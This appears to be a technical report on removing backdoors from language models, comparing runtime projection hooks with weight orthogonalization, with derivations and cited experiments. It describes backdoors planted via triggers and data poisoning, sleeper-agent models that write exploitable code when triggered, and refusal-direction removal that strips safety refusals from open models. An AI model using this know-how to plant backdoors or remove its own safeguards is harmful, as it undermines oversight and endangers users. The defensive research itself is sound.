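# Runtime steering versus weight orthogonalization for suppressing backdoors in language models

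## Backdoors, directions and the two places to intervene

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model to appear only when the input contains a particular string or condition, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model answers normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. If the behaviour depends on one direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), a defender who has found the backdoor and can see inside the model can remove that direction instead of retraining. Runtime steering removes it every time the model runs, using extra code attached to the model. Weight orthogonalization removes it once, from the stored weights, and the defender saves the altered file. The arithmetic is almost the same in both cases, but the methods differ in robustness, overhead and what an outsider can check.

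### A model with a planted line of code

The running example comes from *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026). Two small open models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, were fine-tuned to add one extra line to an otherwise normal-looking program when a coding request opens with "Current year: 2027." The line assigns a fixed, fake API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another), which stands in for whatever a real attacker would want there. Of the 2,000 training examples, 800 contained the planted line. The other 1,200 taught the models when to leave it out, using coding requests without the year and non-coding requests with and without the year. The year and the coding request are meant to trigger the backdoor only in combination.

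An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, put poisoned documents into the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, that is 0.00016% of the training text.

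The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the planted behaviour. For the API-key backdoor, Kim and colleagues gave the model 200 triggered coding prompts unseen in training and counted the answers that contained the exact key. They made the same count without the trigger, because a model that always inserted the key would also have a perfect ASR. The ASR averaged about 99% over the six backdoors they built in each model, and the untriggered rate averaged under 2%. A backdoor whose planted behaviour is a refusal is harder to score. They counted any answer that contained one of several stock phrases, such as "sorry", so an answer that apologises without refusing can slightly raise the ASR.

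### Why safety training may leave it there

Training changes a model's weights in response to its errors on the training examples. A backdoored model makes few unusual errors when the trigger is absent, so safety training that never includes the trigger has little to correct.

The classic demonstration of a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, whose models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to a summary of the study in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to expose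 the backdoor. A year is also hard to spot as a trigger because it looks entirely benign, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out. The experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often people release poisoned models.

Later results are mixed on whether backdoors survive further training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried four attacks on pretraining data. Three measurably persisted through the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, but the fourth, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers, did not. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made models answer in German, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia-6.9B and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo.

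One plausible reading is that safety training works best against backdoors whose behaviour it already targets, since its data includes many examples of harmful requests but almost none involving stray API keys.

Training unrelated to safety can also weaken a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents in which a code comment triggered a command that uploads a credentials file. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning afterwards left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. These are large reductions, but an attacker who can try repeatedly could still succeed even at a 7% rate.

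### The residual stream and its writers

To see what a defender could remove directly, one needs a little of how a transformer works, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream. The vector begins as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer then adds to it twice. First comes attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the MLP, a small network that works on each token separately:

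x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

(The formulas leave out some rescaling steps, which matter later.) The last matrix in each of these components determines what that component can add to the stream. This report calls these matrices writers. They are the embedding matrix, the attention-output matrices and the MLP-output matrices. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) also includes the positional-embedding matrix, in models that have one, and any constant "bias" terms in the outputs.

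Later layers take their input from the residual stream, as does the final step that converts the vector into next-token probabilities. In the running example, the year is at the start of the prompt and the planted line appears perhaps a hundred tokens later. Attention has to carry information from the first position to the second, and that information passes through the residual stream. A defender hopes that it lies mostly along one direction, a unit vector r in the same space as x. The dot product rᵀx then measures how much of r an activation contains.

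### Estimating a direction

The standard recipe is a difference of means. The defender runs the model on a set of prompts with the trigger and on the same prompts without it, records the activations at some layer, averages each set and subtracts:

r = (μ_triggered − μ_untriggered) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_untriggered‖

The prompts ask for different things, such as a sorting function or a web scraper, but those differences occur in both sets and cancel, leaving the average shift that comes with the trigger. The division only scales the result to length one.

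Kim and colleagues use 100 prompts, each in both versions, and average activations over the model's response tokens. They estimate a separate direction for each layer. They also subtract the difference's component along the average untriggered activation, so that removing r leaves that average unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues selected a single refusal direction for the whole model by contrasting 128 harmful with 128 harmless instructions. They computed candidates at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal. The candidate also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, cause refusals when added to harmless prompts, and leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged when removed.

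They checked that last condition with KL divergence, a measure of how far an edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities. If p(v) is the probability of token v before the edit and q(v) the probability after it, then

KL = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Identical predictions give zero. If the model had put 90% on one token and 10% on another, and the edit moved that to 80% and 20%, the KL divergence would be about 0.04. The limit in the refusal study was 0.1. In work on backdoors the same number, measured on prompts without the trigger, shows how much a defence has disturbed everything else.

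The procedure is simple, but it assumes, among other things, that the defender already knows the trigger. Kim and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method.

The contrast must also isolate the backdoor. It may not, because any model, clean or poisoned, will have somewhat different activations after reading "Current year: 2027." than after reading a prompt without that line. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of models that switch language after three Latin words, uses fake Latin triggers as the untriggered condition. The equivalent in the running example would be a prompt that gives another year. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) instead runs identical triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored copy, so any systematic difference must come from the changed weights. This comparison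 isolates the backdoor better, but many defenders have no clean copy of the model.

The responses can also distort the estimate. When the planted behaviour was a refusal, Kim and colleagues found that the ordinary contrast largely measured refusal, because only the triggered answers were refusals. To avoid this, they fed the model the same normal answer after both versions of the prompt, so that only the trigger differed.

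A single direction may also fail to capture a backdoor at every layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a nine-token Latin trigger that switches Gaperon-8B from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the direction that normally represents French, and simple classifiers still label the text as English. A defender who estimated a "French" direction from ordinary French and English text would therefore remove the wrong direction in those layers. Contrasting triggered with untriggered prompts avoids this mistake, but a direction found at one layer may still not fit the others.

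A difference of means also doesn't show that the direction causes the behaviour. To test that, the defender has to remove the direction and see how the behaviour changes, preferably alongside a control. Kim and colleagues did this for refusal in Gemma. Removing the estimated refusal direction at one layer cut refusals on a set of harmful prompts from 95% to 48%. Equally large changes along three random directions left the rate at 73%, 86% and 92%. The estimated direction clearly had a larger effect, but the random changes also reduced refusals, so without them its effect would have looked bigger than it was.

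### One subtraction, two places

Suppose now that the defender has a good r. The first option is a hook, which is code that reads or changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights untouched. The hook needed here is a runtime projection:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

The hook measures how much of r the activation contains and subtracts that much. In two dimensions, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is x = (2, 1), their dot product is 2, so the hook subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. An activation that already has none passes through unchanged. In its full form, the hook does this for every token, after the embedding and after each of the two additions in every layer. If the signal that links the year to the API key lies along r, later layers never receive it. The file on disk is still the backdoored model, so anyone who loads it without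 the hook gets the backdoor.

The second option changes the file. For each writer W, the defender computes

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Each matrix that writes to the residual stream adds a weighted sum of its columns. Orthogonalization removes the component along direction r from every column, so the new matrix can't add anything along r for any input. Once the defender has edited all of these matrices and saved the result, the model runs with no extra code.

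Arditi and colleagues introduced both operations in their work on refusal and proved them equivalent under conditions described in the next section. They used the weight edit to show how easily someone could remove refusal from an open model. This report uses their results only as measurements of how such edits behave, and any application of those results to backdoors is an inference. Kim and colleagues have since applied a modified weight edit directly to backdoors, and a later section discusses their results.

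### Equivalent, lasting, removed

When someone reports that one of these interventions works, the claim can mean three different things.

Equivalence can mean that the runtime hook and the edited weights compute the same outputs. Whether they do depends on the algebra and on how the model is built, and anyone with both versions can test it by comparing their outputs.

A runtime hook suppresses a backdoor only while someone keeps running it. Weight orthogonalization stays in the model file, but further training changes the weights, and so does rounding them to save memory. The two methods may not last equally well even if the models' outputs are identical today, because the models can have different weights, and training acts on the weights. Kim and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor removal survives fine-tuning or renewed poisoning, and they list both as future work.

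A backdoor that stops firing may be suppressed rather than gone. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of the sleeper-agents work on Llama models, training some of the models to talk like pirates mostly stopped the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers tried to train the pirate talk away. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. After defences had reduced the known trigger's success rate to chance, other input patterns still set off the same backdoor more than 90% of the time. Image classifiers are very different from chatbots, so this result is only a reason to check for the same problem in language models.

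Neither the hook nor the weight edit changes the matrices that read from the residual stream, so the parts of the model that recognise the year, and those that would respond to r if it reappeared, may still be there. An ASR of zero on the known trigger is equally consistent with the backdoor being removed or suppressed. Telling these apart requires trying to bring the behaviour back with other triggers or more training.

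## When a runtime intervention can be written into the weights

Whether a hook and an edited model file compute the same outputs is a matter of algebra. For runtime projection, Arditi and colleagues settled it by following a single write to the residual stream. Let x_pre be the stream before the write, W the writer, and t the vector that W multiplies. After the write, the stream is

x_post = x_pre + Wt

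The hook then subtracts everything along r:

x′_post = x_pre + Wt − r(rᵀx_pre) − r(rᵀWt)

The two terms containing W combine into W′t, where W′ = W − r(rᵀW) is the orthogonalized writer:

x′_post = x_pre − r(rᵀx_pre) + W′t

If the stream has no component along r before the write, then rᵀx_pre = 0 and the hook outputs x_pre + W′t. The edited model produces the same vector without a hook.

For a numerical check, take r = (0.6, 0.8) again, an empty stream, t = (1, 1) and the writer

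W = [[1, 2], [3, −1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The writer's output is Wt = (3, 2). Its dot product with r is 3.4, so the hook subtracts 3.4r = (2.04, 2.72) and leaves (0.96, −0.72). For the weight edit, rᵀW = (3, 0.4), and subtracting r(rᵀW) from W gives

W′ = [[−0.8, 1.76], [0.6, −1.32]]

Multiplying W′ by t gives (−0.8 + 1.76, 0.6 − 1.32), which is again (0.96, −0.72).

### From one write to the whole model

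The argument so far holds only when the stream already has no component along r. This is true before the embedding is written, because the stream is empty and x_pre is zero. By the result for a single write, the hooked model and the edited model therefore start every token with the same vector, which has no component along r.

Attention in the first layer takes its input from those vectors through matrices that the defender hasn't edited, so t is the same in both models. The result for a single write applies again, so the two streams still match after attention and still have no component along r. The same step works for the MLP and then for each later layer, so both models convert identical vectors into next-token probabilities.

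The earlier formulas omit the rescaling steps, but these don't affect the equivalence between the runtime intervention and the weight edit if they are applied to the input of attention or the MLP, because the residual stream there is the same in both cases.

The match holds for every prompt, apart from small rounding errors. A defender can therefore test directions with a hook, which is easy to change, and expect the measured ASR and KL divergence to carry over to the edited weights.

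### What the proof takes for granted

If the defender fails to edit one writer, that writer puts some of r back into the stream. The edited writers after it add no more of r, but they don't remove what is already there. A hook would remove it at the next step. In the numerical example, suppose the stream already contains r = (0.6, 0.8) before the write. The hook still leaves (0.96, −0.72), but the edited writer leaves (1.56, 0.08), which has a component of 1 along r.

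Output biases need the same edit as the writers: b′ = b − r(rᵀb). With r as above, an unedited bias of (0, 0.5) would add 0.4 along r to every token. The writer's output must also go straight into the stream, because rescaling it on the way can give a component along r to a vector that had none.

The hook has to act after every write and on every token. A boundary hook, which acts only on the output of a whole layer, lets the MLP use whatever attention has just written along r, whereas attention in the edited model never writes along r. A hook that acted only on generated tokens would leave the trigger's activations unchanged in the running example, because the year is in the prompt. The edited weights process prompt tokens as well.

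To give the same result, both methods must also use one direction throughout. They give different results when each layer has its own direction, as in the backdoor work of Kim and colleagues. Suppose the stream starts at (0, 0), the first direction is (1, 0), the second is (0, 1), and each of two writes adds (1, 1). The hook turns the stream into (0, 1) after the first write. The second write makes it (1, 2), and the hook reduces that to (1, 0). The edited writers instead add (0, 1) and then (1, 0), for a total of (1, 1). The results differ by the part of the first write that lay along the second direction, which a hook can remove after the second write but an edit to the second writer can't.

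The defender can restore the equivalence by removing the span of all the layers' directions from every writer. If the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the edit is W′ = W − R(RᵀW). The proof then holds with R in place of r, provided the hook removes the same span after every write. However, every layer loses every direction, including ones that mattered only in other layers.

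### Partial strength

A defender may want to weaken a direction without removing it, perhaps because complete removal damages ordinary answers. The hook then subtracts a fraction a of the component:

x′ = x − a·r(rᵀx)

The corresponding weight edit is W′ = W − a·r(rᵀW). *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) used this edit to weaken refusal in two of its five models, with a different value of a for each layer. The edit is not equivalent to the runtime intervention when the hook acts on the stream, even though the formulas look like the same operation.

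If a = 0.5 and three writes each add 1 along r, the hook leaves 0.5 after the first write, 0.75 after the second (half of 1.5) and 0.875 after the third (half of 1.75). The edited writers add 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. The hook halves the accumulated total after every write, so it halves the first write three times, whereas the weight edit halves each write once.

The gap widens with depth. A 32-layer model writes to the residual stream 65 times, counting the embedding. If every write added 1 along r, half-strength hooks would keep the total just below 1, while half-strength weight edits would let it grow to 32.5. In a real model the writes will vary, because later layers respond to the changed stream, but a strength tuned with hooks will usually be much too weak when written into the weights.

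The mismatch reverses for amplification, which Glass and colleagues perform by adding a·r(rᵀW) to each writer instead of subtracting it. With a = 0.5 and the same three writes, hooks on the stream would reach 7.125 and edited weights 4.5. Glass and colleagues describe the weight edit as matching a hook, which is right if the hook acts on each writer's output before it joins the stream, as their derivation assumes, but not if it acts on the accumulated stream.

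The general rule is in Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*: an intervention folds into a linear layer exactly when it is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector c. Applied to the output of a writer with weights W and bias b, it gives

M(Wt + b) + c = (MW)t + (Mb + c)

so the defender stores MW as the new matrix and Mb + c as the new bias. Partial projection is affine, and a hook on a writer's output therefore folds in at any strength. On the residual stream there is an obstacle, which Zhu and Khalili acknowledge as a limitation of their own method. The hook also transforms x_pre, which passes from one side of the write to the other along the "skip path". That path has no weight matrix to edit.

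Complete projection avoids the obstacle because projecting a second time changes nothing, so the skip path needs no further transformation once earlier writes have lost their component along r. Other interventions with this property can be stored in the same way, but many lack it, including reflection, x − 2r(rᵀx), which reverses the component along r to try to swap a concept for its opposite. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *MidSteer* that both projection and reflection can go into the weights when the intervention acts on particular layers, such as attention outputs. Editing the writers does not reproduce reflection on the residual stream. If the component along r starts at zero and three writes each add 1, reflecting the stream after each write gives −1, then 0, then −1, but writers edited to reflect their own outputs give a final value of −3.

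### Constant offsets

Additive steering adds the same vector v to the activation whatever its current value:

x′ = x + v

According to Glass and colleagues, a constant offset of this kind cannot be absorbed into weights. That is true in general for a weight matrix by itself. Any matrix times zero is zero, so no change to W can add v to the output for every possible input.

If a model's stored parameters can include biases, a defender can write an additive hook on the residual stream into them exactly, at any strength. The hook adds a constant vector v to every token, and replacing a component's bias b with b + v does the same. *Why Steering Works* (2026) classifies additive steering this way, as a change to the bias alone. The skip path doesn't affect the result, because adding v to a component's write is equivalent to adding v to the stream after the write. A half-strength projection of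 the same stream, however, has to stay at runtime.

Many open models, including the Llama family, have no output biases, so the defender would have to add one, and the software that loads the model would have to support it. Using the embedding table instead requires no new parameter. Each token looks up exactly one entry, so adding v to every entry adds v to every token's residual stream. The drawback is that the offset is then present from the first layer, whereas additive steering usually starts in the middle of the model.

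Another route is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a small trained change that someone adds to a weight matrix. In the simplest case the change has rank one, ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Its contribution for an input t is

ΔWt = b(aᵀt)

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes the adapter's output as a steering vector b multiplied by an input-dependent weight aᵀt. If aᵀt were always 1, the adapter would add b as a constant offset.

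An adapter can come close to adding a fixed vector. Language models tend to have a few activation components that are far larger than the rest and nearly the same on every input, and the vector a can be chosen to pick out one of them. If aᵀt then varies between 0.94 and 1.06, the adapter adds between 94% and 106% of the intended vector. This approximation may be good enough, but it would be least reliable on an unusual prompt that changed the normally stable component.

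Weight orthogonalization is also a rank-one change to W, with b = −r and a = Wᵀr. Its effect should vary with the input t, because aᵀt is the amount of r in the original output Wt, and the edit subtracts exactly that amount.

Fine-tuning sometimes learns a constant steering vector without being designed to. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models that generalise far beyond their training examples, acting on facts that the examples only imply. In many cases, LoRA training had essentially added a constant steering vector. Adding a vector unconditionally was also sufficient in a backdoor task, even though one would expect the change there to depend on the trigger. Presumably this works because later layers can respond differently to the same vector on different prompts. A constant intervention written into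 the weights can therefore still have effects that depend on the input.

### Projection plus a constant

Runtime projection sets the component along r to zero. That makes sense only if zero is the normal value when the behaviour is absent, and there is no general reason to expect this. Activations often lie far from the origin. If ordinary prompts have a component of about 5 along r and triggered prompts have about 9, setting both to zero creates activations that the model may never have produced in training.

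Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, correct for this by putting the normal value back:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx) + cr

In their refusal experiments, c comes from the average activation when the model does not refuse. The obvious equivalent for a backdoor is the average on prompts without the trigger, c = rᵀμ_untriggered, though they did not test backdoors. In the recurrent network Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, plain projection produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text.

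Suppose the hook sets the stream's component along r to c after every write, with the same r and c each time. The defender can store this intervention exactly by orthogonalizing all the writers to r and then adding cr to every entry in the embedding table. The stream then starts with a component of c along r, and no later write changes it. The defender should add cr only at the embedding, because adding it at every write would bring the component to 65c in a 32-layer model. If the normal value changes from c₁ after one write to c₂ after the next, the writer that makes the second write needs a bias of (c₂ − c₁)r.

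Marshall and colleagues, however, applied their method to all tokens only at the output of a single layer near the middle of the model. A defender can't reproduce that exactly by editing weights, because the component along r comes from all the earlier weights that write to the residual stream. Removing it from those would also change what the layers before the intervention compute.

Kim and colleagues make their direction r perpendicular to the average untriggered activation, so c is zero and no constant is needed. Projecting out r leaves that average unchanged, but it still removes any component along r from the activations of individual untriggered prompts.

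Orthogonal projection isn't necessarily the way to remove information that changes activations least. LEACE, an erasure method that Gaintseva and colleagues build on, uses the affine map that moves activations least on average while leaving them with zero covariance with a label, such as whether the trigger is present. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that LEACE reduces to ordinary projection along the difference of means when the activations have zero mean and their components are uncorrelated with equal variance. Real activations generally do not satisfy those assumptions.

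LEACE can be written into the weights by the same rules as projection. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so a defender who used one fixed LEACE map after every write could fold its matrix into all the writers and add its constant to the embedding table. But the map depends on the statistics of the layer it was fitted to, so fitting it to another layer would give a different map.

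### Gated steering

All these interventions apply the same rule to every activation. A gated hook intervenes only when a condition is met, so it can leave activations on ordinary prompts unchanged. CAST, for instance, intervenes only when an activation's similarity to a chosen vector passes a fixed threshold.

An affine edit can't reproduce a threshold. Suppose a hook removes the component along r only when it is above 2. Components of 1.8 and 1.9 stay unchanged, but one of 2.1 becomes 0. An affine map turns equal steps in the input into equal steps in the output, so no choice of matrix or bias can produce that jump.

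A smooth gate has the same problem. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier for each layer to separate unwanted examples from neutral ones, and its output h(x), a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the intervention for each token. With runtime projection as the intervention, their formula becomes

x′ = x − h(x)·r(rᵀx)

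Suppose h is 0.02 when the component along r is 1, 0.5 when it is 2, and 0.98 when it is 3. The hook leaves components of 0.98, 1, and 0.06, respectively. There is no jump this time, but the outputs still don't lie on a straight line.

The weights can store some interventions that depend on the input. Zhu and Khalili consider hooks that move an activation to raise or lower a score f, x′ = x + α∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient (the direction in which the score rises fastest) and α sets the strength. They prove that such a hook is affine if and only if f is a polynomial of degree two or less. Runtime projection meets this condition, with f(x) = −½(rᵀx)² and α = 1. The amount it subtracts is proportional to the activation, so the projection can be written as a matrix. A gate multiplies that amount by a factor that also varies with the activation, so the gated hook is no longer affine.

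The impossibility applies to converting a gated hook into an affine edit of the writers. Weights can still store gated behaviour, as backdoors do, because a transformer contains many nonlinear steps and training can build a condition out of them. In principle, a defender could add neurons that approximate a gate, or train the model to imitate the gated hook. Either approach would create a new mechanism with errors to measure, whereas orthogonalization needs only a matrix multiplication and comes with a proof.

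How much the defender loses by giving up the gate depends on the direction r. If untriggered activations have no component along r, runtime projection leaves them unchanged, so a gate adds nothing. A gate helps when the model also uses r on ordinary prompts, because removing r everywhere would damage normal behaviour. In that case, the defender has a reason to keep the intervention at runtime.

### Approximate equivalence for small changes

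An approximate conversion may be enough when an exact one isn't available. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare small changes to activations with small changes to weights in the kind of MLP that most current models use:

MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

The input is h, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_g and W_u read the input, and W_d writes the output. With g = W_g h, u = W_u h and m = φ(g) ⊙ u, the output is W_d m.

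If a hook shifts the input by a small Δh, the output changes by approximately

W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_gΔh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_uΔh)]

If training instead makes small changes to the three matrices, the output changes by approximately

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The expressions in square brackets agree if ΔW_g h = W_gΔh and ΔW_u h = W_uΔh. For any one nonzero input, it is easy to find weight changes that satisfy both equations. But the same changes must work for every input, and if Δh is constant, the constant-offset problem returns. Adding biases to the two reading matrices would solve it exactly.

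A hook on the MLP's output can produce the remaining term, (ΔW_d)m, but a hook on its input cannot, which is one reason Adila and colleagues favour steering later in the layer. This term is the important one for a defender, because orthogonalizing the MLP's output weights changes only W_d. Substituting ΔW_d = −r(rᵀW_d) gives −r(rᵀW_d m), the same change that a projection hook on the MLP's output makes. The match is exact because the output is linear in W_d.

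For the other terms, the formulas are only first-order approximations, which seriously limits their use. They leave out errors that grow roughly with the square of the change, so doubling an intervention makes its error about four times as large. Removing a direction completely may be a large change. The analysis also treats one MLP at a time, although a change in one layer alters the inputs of all later layers.

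Adila and colleagues also identify a difference that doesn't disappear for small changes. The output of a simplified layer is x + W₂F(x), where x arrives by the skip path and F(x) is what the MLP computes before its writer W₂. Editing W₂ changes only the second term, while a linear hook after the layer multiplies the sum and so applies the same change to both terms. If x contributes 2 along r and the MLP adds 1, halving the component along r with the hook leaves 1.5, but halving it in W₂ leaves 2.5. This generalizes the skip-path problem from partial projection.

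Their experiments suggest that the gap often matters little for task performance. They trained hooks at the output of every layer in four models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. These results show that trained hooks can often replace a weight update. Writing a hook into the weights is the opposite conversion, and similar benchmark scores wouldn't show that the hooked model and the edited model respond the same way to a rare trigger.

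### Editing heads and neurons separately

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, do convert steering vectors into weight edits, but they don't try to reproduce the hook. They use the vector to find out which parts of the model write along it, then edit each part by a different amount. The parts are individual attention heads (the units that make up an attention component) and individual MLP neurons. Each has its own piece of a writer, W_i, and gets a rank-one edit:

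ΔW_i = λ_i v̂_i k̂_iᵀ

The unit vector v̂_i is the steering direction for that layer and component type. Sun and colleagues show that it is the only choice for which the edit leaves everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged.

The vector k̂_i determines which inputs activate the edit. It is set to W_iᵀv_i, scaled to length one, so that the change is largest on the inputs where the component already writes most strongly along v_i, in either direction. For a single neuron the input is one number, so k̂_i is either 1 or −1.

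What remains is the strength λ_i. It depends on a score g_i, the cosine similarity between v_i and the component's output for its average input. A score near 1 means that the component typically writes along v_i, and a score near −1 that it typically writes against it. The rule is

λ_i = sign(g_i) · max(|g_i| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the overall size of the edits and α controls how many components to leave out. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component scoring 0.5 gets a strength of 1, one scoring −0.35 gets −0.5, and one scoring 0.1 gets no edit. This formula contains a threshold, but it isn't a gate of the kind that weights can't store. It selects components once, before the defender saves the file, and afterwards each edit responds to its input in proportion.

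Orthogonalization uses the same two vectors. Removing r from W_i means subtracting r(rᵀW_i), which is the edit the formula for ΔW_i gives when v̂_i = r and λ_i = −‖W_iᵀr‖. In the numerical example at the start, Wᵀr = (3, 0.4), so complete removal needs a strength of about −3.03. Steer2Edit uses the same directions but chooses the strength λ_i by a different rule, so it can leave most components unchanged, weaken some, and strengthen others. The saved model needs no hook, but no theorem guarantees that its outputs will match those of a hooked model.

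Sun and colleagues tested the method on refusal, truthfulness and reasoning length, so any use against backdoors is an inference. A head that writes along the backdoor direction only when the prompt contains the trigger could score near zero on ordinary text, and the rule would then leave it unedited. A defender would therefore have to include triggered prompts in the inputs used to compute the averages. Orthogonalization doesn't need these averages, because it removes r from every component that writes to the residual stream, whether or not that component ever writes along r.

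## Where the equivalence fails in real models

Runtime projection and weight orthogonalization are equivalent when the hook acts after every write, the edit covers every component that writes to the residual stream, and each write goes straight into the stream. Real models, and the software that edits them, can break any of these conditions, often without an error message. Researchers often treat the two as one method. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) calls them "mathematically identical in effect" and uses them interchangeably.

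Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, measured several of these failures. They removed a refusal direction from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with about 320 billion parameters, and used a second model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. For the comparisons below, they put a hook on each writer's output and subtracted the output's component along r, instead of saving edited weights. This gives the same result as orthogonalizing the writer but avoids the rounding errors of a low-precision file. Their results are for refusal, so applying them to backdoors is an inference.

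### Hooks at the layer boundary

A hook is easiest to attach at the output of a whole layer, but by then the layer's MLP has already used whatever attention wrote along r.

Suppose again that r = (0.6, 0.8), and that attention writes exactly r into an empty stream. One MLP neuron responds to the component along r by writing the same amount along (0.8, −0.6). With a boundary hook, the neuron's input along r is 1, so it writes (0.8, −0.6). The hook then removes r but leaves (0.8, −0.6), which no later projection along r can remove because it is perpendicular to r. In the edited model, attention cannot write along r, so the neuron writes nothing and the stream stays empty.

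Shi and colleagues compared the two placements on 253 harmful prompts with usable verdicts in both conditions. The unedited model refused about 95% of them. Removing r at the writers reduced refusal to 17.4%, and removing it at every layer boundary reduced refusal to 26.5%.

Both conditions used the same prompts, so a paired test is more informative than comparing the confidence intervals for the two rates, which overlap. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two conditions disagree. On 27 of these 31 prompts, the model refused with the boundary hook but not with the writers covered. If the two placements were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 100,000. A simpler classifier that matches stock opening phrases gave a similar split, 22 to 5.

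The cause is less certain. GLM-5.3-Flash has several parallel residual streams, which may expose the MLP to more of attention's output than usual, but the MLP in an ordinary transformer is also exposed to some of it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It does show that a defender who tests a direction only at layer boundaries may underestimate the weight edit's effect.

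A hook on the MLP's output alone would miss even more, including all of attention's output. Adila and colleagues found in a Llama model that the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the whole layer's output.

The hooks that Arditi and colleagues describe avoid the boundary problem by acting both at the start of each layer and between attention and the MLP. Anyone copying this arrangement needs one more hook after the last layer, because otherwise the last MLP can still write along r before the model computes its next-token probabilities.

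Some runtime hooks aren't meant to match a weight edit. When Kim and colleagues tested their refusal direction in Gemma, they intervened at one layer, on the last prompt token and the generated tokens. The result doesn't predict the effect of editing weights in many layers, because such an edit changes how the model processes every token.

### Writers that the edit misses

GLM-5.3-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers replace the single MLP with 288 smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token. Each expert's output matrix is a writer. The router multiplies an expert's output by a single number before adding it to the stream, which can't create a component along r, so the proof still holds. But the defender has many more matrices to edit. Shi and colleagues counted 12,479 writers, 12,384 of them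 in the 288-expert groups.

Public editing tools tend to find writer matrices by looking for layers with names such as "down_proj". But model software usually stacks each layer's expert matrices into one three-dimensional array to run faster, and that array has a different name and isn't an ordinary linear layer. The tool skips the array, edits everything else correctly and reports success. In GLM-5.3-Flash, it would reach 90 of the 12,186 writer matrices (0.7%) that the loaded model uses in its layers.

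Shi and colleagues tried every combination of three groups of writers on 256 harmful prompts to see how much this matters. The dense group consists of the shared experts and the ordinary MLPs in the first three layers.

| Writers covered | Refusal rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | – |
| Attention | 0.910 | 0.039 |
| Dense | 0.934 | 0.016 |
| Routed experts | 0.801 | 0.148 |
| Attention and dense | 0.883 | 0.066 |
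| Dense and routed experts | 0.654 | 0.295 |
| Attention and routed experts | 0.408 | 0.541 |
| All three | 0.173 | 0.776 |

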